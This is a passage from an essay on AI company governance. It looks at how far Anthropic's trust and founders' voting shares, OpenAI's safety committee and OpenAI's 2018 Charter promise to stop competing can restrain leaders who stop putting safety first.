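If Anthropic's chief executive came to prefer speed to safety, the trust could not dismiss him or stop a release. It would have to persuade the directors it had appointed to act, or replace them with people who would. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust's appointees have also not always held a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported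 in early October that one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, with the chief executive casting the deciding vote in a tie.

The trust also has less power over the founders than over their successors. Since the share sale, the seven founders have jointly held 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. In the filing, as quoted by The Standard, Anthropic defends the founders' voting power by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true today, but the arrangement gives the most freedom to the people who made the original promise, so it offers little protection if their values change.

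The founders could also lose control of their votes if they disagree. According to Popular AI, if most of the remaining founders can't agree on how to use their joint share, its votes will generally follow those of the ordinary voting shares. So if the founders disagreed over safety when shareholders were electing a director, the investors could decide the election.

Trustees can change their minds too, and Anthropic has not published the agreement that governs them. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Still, trustees can use their judgment, which gives them an advantage over a fixed rule. If leaders have really learned that a pause would do harm, trustees can consider their evidence, whereas a rule without exceptions would still require the pause.

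OpenAI's safety committee has power closer to that of the Russian's wife, since it can refuse a release that the chief executive wants. OpenAI set out this power in a memorandum with California's attorney general, so the company presumably can't withdraw it as easily as Anthropic withdrew its commitment. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. But Altman or someone he designates still makes most decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release. Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for directors who serve on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". If she is right, the prospect of profit could distort the judgment of both the leaders and the people who are supposed to check them.

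A legal power is also of little use if the people who hold it can't use it and keep their positions. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its right to dismiss Altman, then reversed itself within days. The episode shows that employees and investors can force a board to reverse a decision it had the right to make. It doesn't show how a board would fare if it stopped a dangerous model and explained why, because a later review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

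### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI tried to deal with rivalry in advance in its 2018 Charter. It promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI suggested that the promise might apply, for example, if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

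The promise has one advantage over a pause commitment. Because it applies only when the competitor is careful, leaders can't use the fear of being overtaken by a careless one as an excuse to break it. By helping the careful competitor, OpenAI would also reduce the pressure on both companies to hurry.

But OpenAI's leaders would decide whether a competitor qualified, and rivalry is especially likely to distort that decision. Nolan (2026) describes OpenAI as Anthropic's "bitter rival". People who have spent years trying to beat another company may find it hard to admit that it shares their values and can be trusted with the most powerful technology in the world. If the leaders' values had changed, they would judge the competitor by their new values and might conclude that a more cautious company did not share them. Their successors could do the same. The promise would have been harder to escape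 if OpenAI had named an outsider to decide when a competitor qualifies.
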